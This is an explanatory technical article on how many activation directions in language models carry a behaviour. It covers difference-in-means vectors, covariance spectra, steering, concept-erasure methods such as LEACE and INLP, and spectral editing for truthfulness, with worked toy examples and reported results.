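# How many directions in a language model's activations carry a behaviour

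## Activations, directions and covariance

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers often find that a behaviour, such as refusing a request or giving a true answer, goes along with a shift of the whole list in roughly one direction. If a few directions carry the behaviour, an engineer can measure or alter it by working only on those directions.

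### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and sends that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update for the vector x of token i in one layer as

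x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ), then new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus the output of every block so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. An activation, written h below, is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer.

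Because the design is additive, one could rotate the whole space, rotate the model's weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. So a single coordinate of an activation need not mean anything by itself. The natural unit is a direction, a vector v of length one that may mix all the coordinates. The component of h along v is the number vᵀh, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

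In the simplest sense, stated in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a direction carries a behaviour when the activation's component along it rises as the behaviour becomes more present. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that many concepts work this way. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, write it as h = b + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ, where h is the activation, b is a constant vector, the v's are nearly perpendicular directions and each α is the amount of the corresponding v in h. A concept may correspond to one v or to several.

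The linear representation hypothesis does not hold for every concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle and so represent in two dimensions. They also describe a case where how linear a concept appeared depended on how it was defined. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers could tell black stones from white only 62–75% of the time, but "my" stones from "your" stones 99% of the time.

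### From contrasting texts to a difference in means

To find a direction, researchers collect pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrate this for honesty with the question whether the sky is often blue, answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". They run both versions through the model, record the activation at the answer token and subtract one from the other to get a contrast vector. They then average the contrast vectors from many pairs to get the direction. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, apply five pairs of contrasting prompts to 100 questions each, which yields 500 contrast vectors per concept at every layer.

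The texts need not come in pairs. Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get the difference in means. When the texts are paired, this vector equals the average difference between the paired texts' activations.

The choice of texts affects the resulting vector. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions in seven prompt formats. The cosine similarity between these vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, although they steered the model about equally well.

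A toy example with three coordinates and two pairs of texts illustrates the arithmetic. The last two columns give the components along two directions that appear again later.

| Text | Behaviour | Activation | Along (1, −1, 0)/√2 | Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | present | (4, 2, 1) | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 1b | absent | (1, 3, 1) | −1.41 | 2.83 |
| 2a | present | (−2, −4, 1) | 1.41 | −4.24 |
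| 2b | absent | (−3, −1, 1) | −1.41 | −2.83 |

The contrast vectors are (3, −1, 0) and (1, −3, 0). Their average, (2, −2, 0), is the difference in means. Scaling this to length one gives v = (1, −1, 0)/√2, or about (0.71, −0.71, 0).

### Covariance, eigenvalues and singular values

The variance of a coordinate is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their distances from their means, and it is positive when the two tend to rise together. In the toy case the first two coordinates have mean zero, so the variance of each is 30/4 = 7.5 and their covariance is 22/4 = 5.5. The third coordinate never moves. The covariance matrix collects all of this:

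```
7.5  5.5  0
5.5  7.5  0
0    0    0
```

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalue is also the variance of the data along that direction. Here (1, 1, 0)/√2 has eigenvalue 13, v has eigenvalue 2 and (0, 0, 1) has eigenvalue 0. Statisticians call the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, sorted by eigenvalue, the principal components. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, which is two here.

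The leading direction holds 13/15 of the variance, or 87%, but doesn't help distinguish the behaviour, because its average component is zero both with and without it. The direction might reflect the topic or length of the texts. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) likewise points out that a high-variance direction in a language model need not distinguish the behaviour.

A cross-covariance matrix contains the covariance of each coordinate of one vector with each coordinate of another. If the second vector is a single label, 1 for present and 0 for absent, the matrix has only one column, so its rank is at most one. Here that column is (0.5, −0.5, 0), the difference in means divided by four.

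Singular value decomposition extends these ideas to any rectangular matrix. It writes a matrix D as LΣRᵀ, where L and R have perpendicular columns of length one and Σ holds the singular values in decreasing order. Put differently, it splits D into a sum of rank-one pieces, each with its own strength. With the two contrast vectors as the rows of D, the split is

```
3  -1  0       2  -2  0        1   1  0
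1  -3  0   =   2  -2  0   +   -1  -1  0
```

The piece with the repeated row (2, −2, 0) has singular value 4 and lies along v. The remainder has singular value 2 and lies along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The squares, 16 and 4, are the nonzero eigenvalues of DᵀD, so the piece along v accounts for 80% of the total squared size of D. No other rank-one matrix is closer to D. The spectrum of a matrix is the ordered list of its singular values. A matrix is nearly low-rank when a few of its singular values are much larger than the rest.

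Many analyses subtract the average row before the decomposition, which can change the answer. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) subtract it in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* so that the components reflect covariance and not an offset in the mean. In the toy case, this leaves the rows (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), a matrix of rank one whose only direction is perpendicular to the difference in means. The leading direction of a centred matrix of contrast vectors therefore need not point the same way as the difference in means.

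### Two edits

The simplest way to use a direction is to add it to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv,

where the number α sets the strength. With α = 2.83, text 1b moves from (1, 3, 1) to (3, 1, 1), and its component along v goes from −1.41 to 1.41, the value of the texts that show the behaviour. Researchers call this steering.

The other basic edit removes what is there. Let U be a matrix whose columns are k orthonormal directions, i.e. of length one and perpendicular to each other. Projecting them out gives

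h′ = h − UUᵀh.

Here Uᵀh lists the activation's components along the k directions, and UUᵀh is the part of the activation that lies in the subspace those directions span (the set of all their linear combinations). Projecting v out of (1, 3, 1) leaves (2, 2, 1). Projecting out both v and (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves (0, 0, 1).

Adding a vector shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas projecting it out shifts each activation by however much is needed to make its component along that vector zero. Researchers also tend to apply the two edits in different places. Arditi and colleagues, for example, add their vector at one layer but project it out at every layer and token position.

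Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to cause the behaviour, while projecting it out tests whether the model relies on it. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding one direction reliably switched the language several models wrote in, but removing it did not completely erase the identity of the language. The paper concludes that the direction is part of a broader representation, which may be spread over many other directions.

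### Predicting, varying and changing

A claim that a behaviour "has dimension two" can mean that two components are enough to predict whether the behaviour is present, that the contrast vectors vary over two directions, or that changing the behaviour requires editing two directions.

These counts can all differ. In the toy case, one component, along v, predicts the behaviour without error, while the contrast vectors vary over two directions. Which directions change the behaviour depends on the later layers, which the covariance matrix does not describe. Suppose the later layers produce the behaviour whenever the third coordinate exceeds 3. Then adding a multiple of v never causes the behaviour, but adding 3 × (0, 0, 1) causes it in all four texts, even though the third coordinate has zero variance and so predicts nothing.

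The same division appears in theory. According to Lee and colleagues' survey, Park and co-authors split the linear representation hypothesis into three claims: all contrasting pairs of a concept share a subspace, a linear classifier can measure the concept, and adding a vector can modify it. Park and co-authors proved that a suitable way of measuring angles unifies these claims. Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only a model's last layer, while most edits are made in the middle layers.

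In practice, directions that predict a behaviour are easy to find. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small open model from Google, about invented things such as the capital of "Norlandia". They built two directions by different methods, and each separated invented from real entities almost perfectly. The two were nearly perpendicular to each other (cosine 0.11) and to a direction that makes the model decline to answer (cosines −0.06 and 0.12). Adding the difference in means made the model fabricate more. If several nearly perpendicular directions can each predict a behaviour alone, showing that one direction is enough to predict it does not single out any of them. For a choice of output format, however, the same study found one direction that both detected the behaviour and flipped it.

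Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, offer a more controlled comparison. A good probe, a classifier that reads a behaviour off an activation, should discount directions along which texts of the same class differ a lot. The classical method multiplies the difference in means Δμ by the inverse of the within-class covariance Σ. Sadeghi and Becker tested the family (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where I is the identity matrix. A small λ applies the full correction, and a very large λ gives back the plain difference in means. They compared steering directions at a fixed side effect on unrelated text, so that no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, covering truthfulness and sentiment in three recent models, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best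 probe was. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar result for conflicts between instructions, where the direction with the best separation was not the best one to add.

Part of the reason may be that most directions have little effect on the model's output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly the output responds to small movements of an activation. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the median effective number of sensitive directions ranged from 23 to 47, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Difference-in-means directions had 26% more influence on the output than linear probe directions. The sensitive directions change with context, so these counts apply to one activation at a time, not to a fixed set of directions that would serve for all texts.

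Different ways of counting directions can give very different results, which is easiest to see in a smaller system. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) studied a recurrent network, not a language model, on a task that involves tracking a location. Four principal components were enough to track the location, but full performance required 15, and more than 35 at unfamiliar speeds. The sixth component accounted for 4.1% of the variance, but holding it fixed cut performance on one version of the task by 93%.

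### The claim that behaviours are nearly low-rank

Much current work still assumes that a behaviour occupies a small subspace. Sharma and colleagues represent refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) this way in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They stack contrast vectors, take the singular value decomposition and keep two directions. *HeadEdit* (2026) uses nearly the same method and keeps the first r directions. Arditi and colleagues describe refusal with a single direction.

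The full claim is that the singular values of matrices built from contrasting texts fall so steeply that a few directions hold nearly all the variance, so editing one or a few directions should work about as well as editing many. This inference needs separate evidence, because how activations vary does not by itself show which edits change behaviour. Sharma and colleagues use the decomposition to estimate a subspace, then test whether that subspace matters by projecting it out on held-out prompts rather than inferring its importance from variance.

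## The covariance between activations and behaviour labels

The label covariance is a widely used matrix that gives the cross-covariance between activations and labels recording which behaviour each text shows. Its spectrum is steep whatever the model does. With a yes/no label, it has at most one non-zero singular value, because it is a multiple of the difference between the mean activations of the two groups of texts. Finding a single direction this way therefore shows which direction separates the groups on average, but not how many directions the behaviour occupies.

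### Building the matrix

Suppose each of n texts belongs to one of c classes, such as "refuses" and "complies". Text i has an activation hᵢ and a one-hot label zᵢ, a list of c numbers with a 1 in the position of the text's class and 0 everywhere else. Three steps produce the label covariance:

1. Centre the activations by subtracting their overall mean μ from each one.
2. Multiply each centred activation, written as a column, by its label, written as a row. This gives a table with c columns that holds the centred activation in the column of its class and zeros in the others.
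3. Average the n tables.

In symbols,

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ)zᵢᵀ.

Centring the labels as well would change nothing, because the centred activations add up to zero.

If class j makes up a share pⱼ of the texts and its activations have mean μⱼ, then column j of C is pⱼ(μⱼ − μ). *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) uses this identity in its proofs. C therefore depends only on the sizes and means of the classes, not on how widely the activations spread around those means. Researchers can compute such a matrix at every layer. *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares layers by summing the singular values of a related matrix.

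### Two classes leave one direction

Let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference in means between texts with the behaviour and texts without it. If the two classes are the same size, the overall mean lies halfway between the class means, so μ₁ − μ = δ/2 and μ₀ − μ = −δ/2. Each class has a share of ½, so the columns of C are δ/4 and −δ/4:

C = ¼ δ (1, −1).

This is a single column times a single row, so its rank is one (or zero, if δ is zero). The row (1, −1) has length √2. Scaling both vectors to length one gives the singular value decomposition:

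C = [‖δ‖/(2√2)] · [δ/‖δ‖] · [(1, −1)/√2].

The covariance has only one direction, that of the difference in means δ. When half the texts show the behaviour, its only nonzero singular value is ‖δ‖/(2√2). When a share p of the texts shows it, the singular value is √2·p(1 − p)‖δ‖ and the direction stays the same.

For c classes, the columns pⱼ(μⱼ − μ) add up to zero, since the overall mean μ is the weighted average of the class means. Each column is therefore minus the sum of the others, so at most c − 1 of them are linearly independent.

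This proof applies to any set of vectors, so splitting random vectors into two groups also gives a matrix of rank one. With three or more classes, the singular values do carry information about the model. Four classes allow three non-zero singular values, and if two of those are close to zero, the four class means lie almost on a line.

### What happens without centring

Suppose the mean activation is (3, 10, 0) with the behaviour and (1, 10, 0) without it, and the classes are the same size. The difference in means is (2, 0, 0). The large second coordinate is the same in both classes. With and without step 1, the matrices are

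```
centred           uncentred
0.5  -0.5         1.5  0.5
0     0           5    5
0     0           0    0
```

The centred matrix has one non-zero singular value, 2/(2√2) = 0.71. The uncentred matrix has two, 7.21 and 0.69. The larger one accounts for 99% of the matrix's squared size, but its direction, (0.20, 0.98, 0), is almost exactly that of the shared mean (2, 10, 0). The smaller one's direction, (0.98, −0.20, 0), is close to that of δ. Keeping only the dominant direction would therefore discard nearly everything that separates the classes, while projecting it out would leave the class means 1.96 apart, compared with 2 before.

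This may explain a puzzling result in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022), which presents spectral attribute removal (SAL). SAL takes the singular value decomposition of the label covariance and projects out its leading directions. The paper applies it to GloVe, an older type of representation with one fixed vector per word, using 7,500 words associated with men and 7,500 associated with women. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly, even after SAL removed one direction. Removing a second cut accuracy to 50.2%. A centred matrix for two classes has only one meaningful direction, so this looks more like the result of an uncentred matrix whose leading direction mostly reflects the mean shared by both groups. However, Shao and colleagues assume centred vectors in their derivation and do not offer this explanation.

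The same example shows the risk of choosing directions by spectral decay. Shao and colleagues stop at the first k for which the largest singular value exceeds the (k+1)th by a chosen factor. In the uncentred matrix above, that ratio is 7.21/0.69, or about 10.4, at k = 1. With a threshold of 10, the procedure would stop after removing the shared mean and leave the behaviour in place.

### More labels, longer spectra

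Researchers can lengthen the spectrum without changing the model or the texts, simply by labelling the texts in more detail.

| Labels | Columns of C | Most non-zero singular values |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no label, one-hot | 2 | 1 |
| c exclusive classes, one-hot | c | c − 1 |
| One numerical score | 1 | 1 |
| One behaviour graded in g levels, one-hot | g | g − 1 |
| m yes/no behaviours, one column each | m | m |
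| m behaviours with g levels each, one-hot | m × g | m(g − 1) |

With ten behaviours graded on a five-point scale, the covariance matrix can have up to 40 non-zero singular values. If the researcher reduces each grade to yes or no, it can have at most ten, even though the activations are the same.

With several behaviours, the relative sizes of the singular values depend on how much the behaviours' differences in means overlap. If two behaviours have columns of the same length ℓ and cosine similarity ρ ≥ 0, the singular values are ℓ√(1 + ρ) and ℓ√(1 − ρ). These are equal when the columns are perpendicular. When ρ = 0.9, the leading direction holds 95% of the matrix's squared size. A large gap between the singular values can come from the model or from the choice of texts. For example, if every text that flatters the user also contains a false statement and no other text does, flattery and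 falsehood have the same labels, so their columns are identical regardless of the model.

Labelling each grade of a behaviour separately can reveal directions that are lost when the grades are combined into a single numeric score. Suppose equal numbers of texts show a behaviour not at all, mildly and strongly, with mean activations (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0). With one-hot labels, the covariance matrix has singular values of 0.47 and 0.27, along the first and second coordinates. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, it has the single column (0.67, 0, 0), which omits the second coordinate, where the mild texts differ from the other two groups.

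Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved that after projecting out this single column, no linear formula can predict a numerical label with a smaller squared error than always guessing the label's average. In the example, though, a linear classifier could still pick out the mild texts without error, because the projection leaves their second coordinate unchanged.

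The limit on rank comes entirely from the labels. Qiu and colleagues instead correlate activations for a model's ordinary answers with activations for desirable or undesirable answers. Their matrices have one column for each activation coordinate, so the number of classes does not limit the number of directions.

### Equal means defeat linear classifiers

Concept erasure is the study of edits that make a label unpredictable from a vector. Much of the early work tried to remove gender from representations of words. Belrose and colleagues proved that, for one-hot labels, the following conditions are equivalent:

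- Every class has the same mean activation.
- The label covariance is zero.
- No linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.

A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. It is convex if the penalty for the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

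For the first half of the proof, suppose all classes have the same mean. Because the penalty is convex, its average over a class is at least the penalty at the class's average prediction. For a linear predictor, that average prediction is the prediction at the class mean, which is the same for every class, so the predictor can do no better than a constant guess. For the second half, suppose the means differ. Starting from the best constant guess, we can lower the cross-entropy by giving the predictor a small weight along a difference between class means.

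It follows that after an edit of the form h′ = Ph + b, no linear predictor can do better than a constant one exactly when P maps every column of C to zero. For a yes/no label, projecting out δ does this. For c classes, removing c − 1 directions is always enough.

Many choices of P meet the condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that meets it with the smallest average squared change to the activations. For a yes/no label it reduces to

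h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, here assumed to have an inverse. The edit moves activations only along δ, but it works out how far to move each one from its component along Σ⁻¹δ. That is the direction of the classical probe that Sadeghi and Becker compared with steering directions. LEACE thus uses one direction to measure the behaviour and another to remove it.

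For example, suppose a text's topic a and behaviour z are independent and each is either 1 or −1. If the activation is (a, a + z), the mean activation for texts with z = 1 minus the mean for texts with z = −1 is (0, 2).

| a | z | Activation | δ projected out | LEACE | Classifier's direction projected out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| 1 | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
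| −1 | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

Projecting out δ sets the whole second coordinate to zero, including the part that came from the topic. LEACE subtracts only z and leaves the topic in both coordinates. Both edits hide the behaviour completely, but the average squared change is 2 for the projection and 1 for LEACE.

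In real models this difference can be large. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, a 2023 language model. The model's error in predicting text, in bits per byte, was 0.69 before the edit, 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after SAL at full rank. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. LEACE and SAL removed equally many directions, so the number of directions alone does not determine how much an edit disturbs a model.

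### Why iterative projection removes so many directions

An influential earlier method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), gave a very different estimate of how many directions a label needs. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the label, projects out the classifier's weight vector, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier does better than guessing the most common class. They ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, and trained 300 classifiers to remove gender from the representations of BERT, a 2018 language model. They concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions.

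The count is so high because a classifier's weight vector usually differs from the difference in means. In the last example, the best linear classifier uses (−1, 1), since subtracting the first coordinate from the second gives z exactly. Projecting out that direction produces the last column of the table, where the class means still differ by (1, 1). INLP then projects out (1, 1) in a second round, so it removes two directions where one was enough, and nothing is left, including the topic.

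*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* gives the general version for linear regression. For centred data, INLP first removes the direction of the regression weights, which are the covariance between activations and label multiplied by Σ⁻¹. Removing the direction of the covariance itself would complete the erasure in one step. The classifiers in the GloVe experiments were support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, point out that the points near the gap determine the classifier's direction. Points deeper inside each class hardly affect it, although they affect the class means.

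Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore projected out the difference in means. On the GloVe gender data, one projection cut a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach that level. With a third class of neutral words, they used two projections, one fewer than the number of classes, and accuracy fell to 34.2%. INLP took 12 rounds to reach 34.9%.

The extra rounds improved the match between the vectors and human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, but most of this improvement came from removing dimensions in general, not from removing more gender information. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got an average of 0.478 by following their one projection with 34 random ones.

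A single projection can fail when a few outliers pull a class mean away from most of the class's texts. Projecting out δ then leaves most of the two classes easy to separate. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed a kind of multidimensional median instead of the mean, but computing it exactly takes too much computation for vectors with hundreds of coordinates.

The same arithmetic holds with more labels. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, it reduced the rank by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced the rank by 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than chance. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends mean projection and LEACE over INLP for testing what information a model uses, because INLP also removes unrelated information. Its version of mean projection uses one vector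 per class, calculated by subtracting the mean of the rest from the class mean, although one of these vectors is always redundant.

More recent models show the same contrast. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, erased seven traits, including sycophancy and humour, from activations of three Qwen and Llama models. On held-out data, the average accuracy of new classifiers at detecting the traits fell from 89.3% to 66.3% after LEACE removed one direction, and to 66.9% after INLP removed 20. Removing one or 20 random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy stayed above 50% probably because each eraser was fitted to only 120 examples, which makes the estimate of δ noisy.

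For any yes/no label, there is one direction whose removal equalises the class means, even if the model spreads the behaviour over hundreds of directions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studied whether five language models' activations indicate that an answer is correct. It removed one direction with R-LACE, a method from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* that trains a projection and a classifier against each other. The AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, fell from between 0.77 and 0.94 to about 0.5. With 32 rounds of INLP instead, it was still between 0.58 and 0.75. The paper takes this as support for a low-dimensional representation of correctness, but the R-LACE result does not show that the representation is low-dimensional, and the large number of INLP rounds does not show that it is high-dimensional.

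### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two classes can have equal means and still be distinguishable. In the four-text example used earlier to introduce covariance, projecting out v leaves the texts with the behaviour at 4.24 and −4.24 along the remaining varying direction, and those without it at 2.83 and −2.83. Both classes average zero, so the condition for linear erasure holds, but a classifier that squares the component can separate them perfectly. Even a threshold at 3.5 classifies three of the four texts correctly. The guarantee allows this because it covers convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AUC in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, and add that the guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the eraser.

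In practice, a lot of nonlinear information can survive. *Null It Out* reports that a small neural network still recovered gender from the GloVe data with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP. The accuracy was 81.6% after the single projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, so INLP's 34 extra directions did not protect against nonlinear classifiers either. Shao and colleagues found that nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender after SAL removed 30 directions.

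Shao and colleagues also built a version of SAL that works on nonlinear functions of the vectors. Removing two directions in that larger space reduced classifiers of the matching type to about chance. However, Belrose and colleagues note that erasers fitted to one family of nonlinear functions tend to fail against others. They conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *MANCE* (2026) constrains existing erasers to keep edited vectors close to those a model naturally produces. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) applies a LEACE-based projection and then learns a further projection of adjustable rank. It finds no rank that is best in general, because removing more directions hides the concept better but destroys more of the other information.

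Linear information can survive too, within subgroups. *Null It Out* gives the example of a set of biographies in which no linear classifier can predict gender overall, but one could still predict it among the nurses. He et al. tested this with 85 pairs of attributes of face photographs, using four image models. In all four, after LEACE had removed one attribute of a pair, that attribute remained detectable among photographs that shared the other. Equalising the class means within each of g groups can require removing up to g directions, so even for a yes/no label, the number of directions depends on the groups within which the label must be erased.

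The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so they could in principle use the information that survives, but whether a model does so is a separate question. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) examined small transformers trained to translate sentences or convert them into logical form. The researchers used LEACE to remove all the syntactic information they had labelled, and concluded from the results that most of the syntactic information these models use is linear. To check the erasure, they trained new linear classifiers on the edited activations. These classifiers recovered the removed labels with at most 9.7% accuracy.

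## Spectra from paired and contrasting texts

Unlike the label covariance, a matrix that compares activations with other activations can have hundreds of non-zero singular values even for a yes/no behaviour. Researchers build such matrices from the covariance between a prompt's activation and the activations for good and bad answers to it, from contrast vectors, or by subtracting the covariance of activations on some texts from that on others. However, the variety, pairing or number of the texts can also produce many non-zero singular values, as can the behaviour itself.

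### Spectral editing of activations

Qiu and colleagues published spectral editing in 2024 and tested it mainly on LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, a model from 2023. For truthfulness they used HaluEval, a set of questions that each come with a factual and a hallucinated answer. For each question they record three activations at the last token: h for the prompt alone, h⁺ for the prompt with the factual answer and h⁻ for the prompt with the hallucinated one. These are outputs of a layer's MLP block, not values of the residual stream. The method then has five steps:

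1. Compute two cross-covariances, Ω₊ = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ(hᵢ⁺)ᵀ and Ω₋ = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ(hᵢ⁻)ᵀ. The derivation assumes that h, h⁺ and h⁻ each have mean zero.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of each. The left singular vectors are directions for the prompt's activation. Each singular value is the covariance between the prompt's component along such a direction and the answer's component along the matching right singular vector.
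3. Choose a threshold K. For each matrix, find the smallest k for which the first k squared singular values make up at least a share K of the total.
4. From Ω₊, keep the first k₊ left directions. From Ω₋, drop the first k₋ and keep the rest.
5. While the model runs, project each activation onto both sets of directions, add the two results, and rescale every coordinate so that its overall size across the text's tokens is the same as before.

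They apply this at every token in the last L layers, where they found the most information about truthfulness in most models.

The merging in step 5 has a simple form. Let P₊ be the projection onto the first k₊ directions of Ω₊, and P₋ the projection onto the first k₋ directions of Ω₋. Keeping "the rest" of Ω₋ means applying I − P₋, so before rescaling the edited activation is

P₊h + (I − P₋)h = h + (P₊ − P₋)h.

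Wherever the two sets of leading directions coincide, the edit does nothing. It acts only through the difference between them.

For example, suppose u = (1, 1)/√2 and w = (1, −1)/√2 are two perpendicular directions. A prompt's component along u is 3 or −3, depending on its topic. Independently of the topic, its component along w is 1 or −1, depending on whether the question invites a common misconception. Factual and hallucinated answers both keep the prompt's component along u, but a factual answer doubles the component along w and a hallucinated answer sets it to zero. Then Ω₊ has singular values 9 and 2, and Ω₋ has 9 and 0. The topic accounts for 81/85, or 95.3%, of the squared size of Ω₊.

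| K | k₊ | k₋ | Effect before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 1 | None, since P₊ = P₋ |
| 99.8% | 2 | 1 | Doubles the component along w |

At K = 99.8%, the rescaling then multiplies both components by 0.88. At K = 95%, the method keeps only the topic because the spectrum is steep. Both kinds of answer share the topic, so the edit disappears.

### Content that the texts share

Subtracting the two matrices leaves the cross-covariance between the prompt's activation and the contrast vector:

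Ω₊ − Ω₋ = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)ᵀ.

Steering with a difference in means works best when the contrast vector is the same for every question. In that case, centring h⁺ and h⁻ removes the vector completely, and Ω₊ and Ω₋ are identical. Spectral editing therefore responds only to the part of the contrast that changes with the prompt. Skipping the centring would not help much, because it would add to each matrix a term whose left direction is the average prompt activation, not the difference in means.

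Most of either spectrum probably reflects content that the texts share. In the paper's sample texts for TruthfulQA, the truthful and untruthful versions have the same instruction, six solved questions and new question, and differ only in the final answer. Qiu and colleagues found that the singular values fell roughly exponentially across the model's layers, but this may reflect variation among the questions more than the number of directions truthfulness needs. The spectrum of Ω₊ − Ω₋ would be a better guide to the behaviour.

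The number of texts also limits the spectrum. Every column of Ω₊ is a combination of the n prompt activations, so n questions give a rank of at most n, or n − 1 after centring. Qiu and colleagues got a small improvement from only 25 questions, which allow at most 25 non-zero singular values in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the spectrum would have been low-dimensional whatever the model's activations were. Their best result used 2,000 questions.

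The columns of Ω₋ are combinations of the same prompt activations, so at K = 100% the two matrices would normally span the same subspace. P₊ would then equal P₋, and the edit would again disappear. Useful values of K therefore lie between a low value, where both matrices contribute the same shared content, and 100%. Qiu and colleagues tried 95%, 99%, 99.5% and 99.99% while editing the last one to five layers, and accuracy peaked at about 99.5%. They attribute the decline above 99.5% to noise in the positive examples, but the shrinking difference between P₊ and P₋ could also explain it.

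With an exponential spectrum, small changes in K greatly change the number of directions kept. If each singular value is 0.9 times the one before, K = 95% keeps 15 directions, 99.8% keeps 30 and 99.99% keeps 44. The best threshold therefore kept directions well beyond the steepest part of the spectrum.

### Effects on truthfulness

The main test was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, many of which invite common misconceptions. Its MC1 score is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the best answer the highest likelihood. The best settings were K = 99.8% and L = 21, and Qiu and colleagues used the same threshold for both matrices.

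| Edit to LLaMA-2-Chat-7B | MC1 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.96 |
| Full spectral editing | 39.41 |
| Positive projection only | 26.56 |
| Negative projection only | 34.88 |
| Both, averaged without rescaling | 35.86 |
| Positive and negative roles reversed | 35.13 |
| Full, built from activations averaged over all tokens | 36.96 |

The gain of 2.45 points amounts to about 20 questions. On five other models, from Gemma 2B to LLaMA-2 70B, the gain was between 0.1 and 0.8 points. When the edited LLaMA-2-Chat-7B wrote its own answers, its truthfulness score rose from 47.36 to 50.67, but its informativeness score fell from 69.40 to 68.05. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only slightly, from 33.29% to 33.66%. The edit changed scores on tests of common sense, mathematics and general knowledge by at most 0.7 points.

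The two one-sided edits show that even when the spectrum is steep, a direction's share of the covariance can be a poor guide to its importance to the model. The positive projection keeps only the directions that hold 99.8% of the squared size of Ω₊, and it lowered MC1 by more than ten points. The negative projection removes the directions that hold 99.8% of the squared size of Ω₋, and it lowered MC1 by only two. In this model, the many directions with almost no covariance mattered more for the task than the few leading ones. The test is incomplete because the edit leaves the attention blocks and the first 11 layers unchanged.

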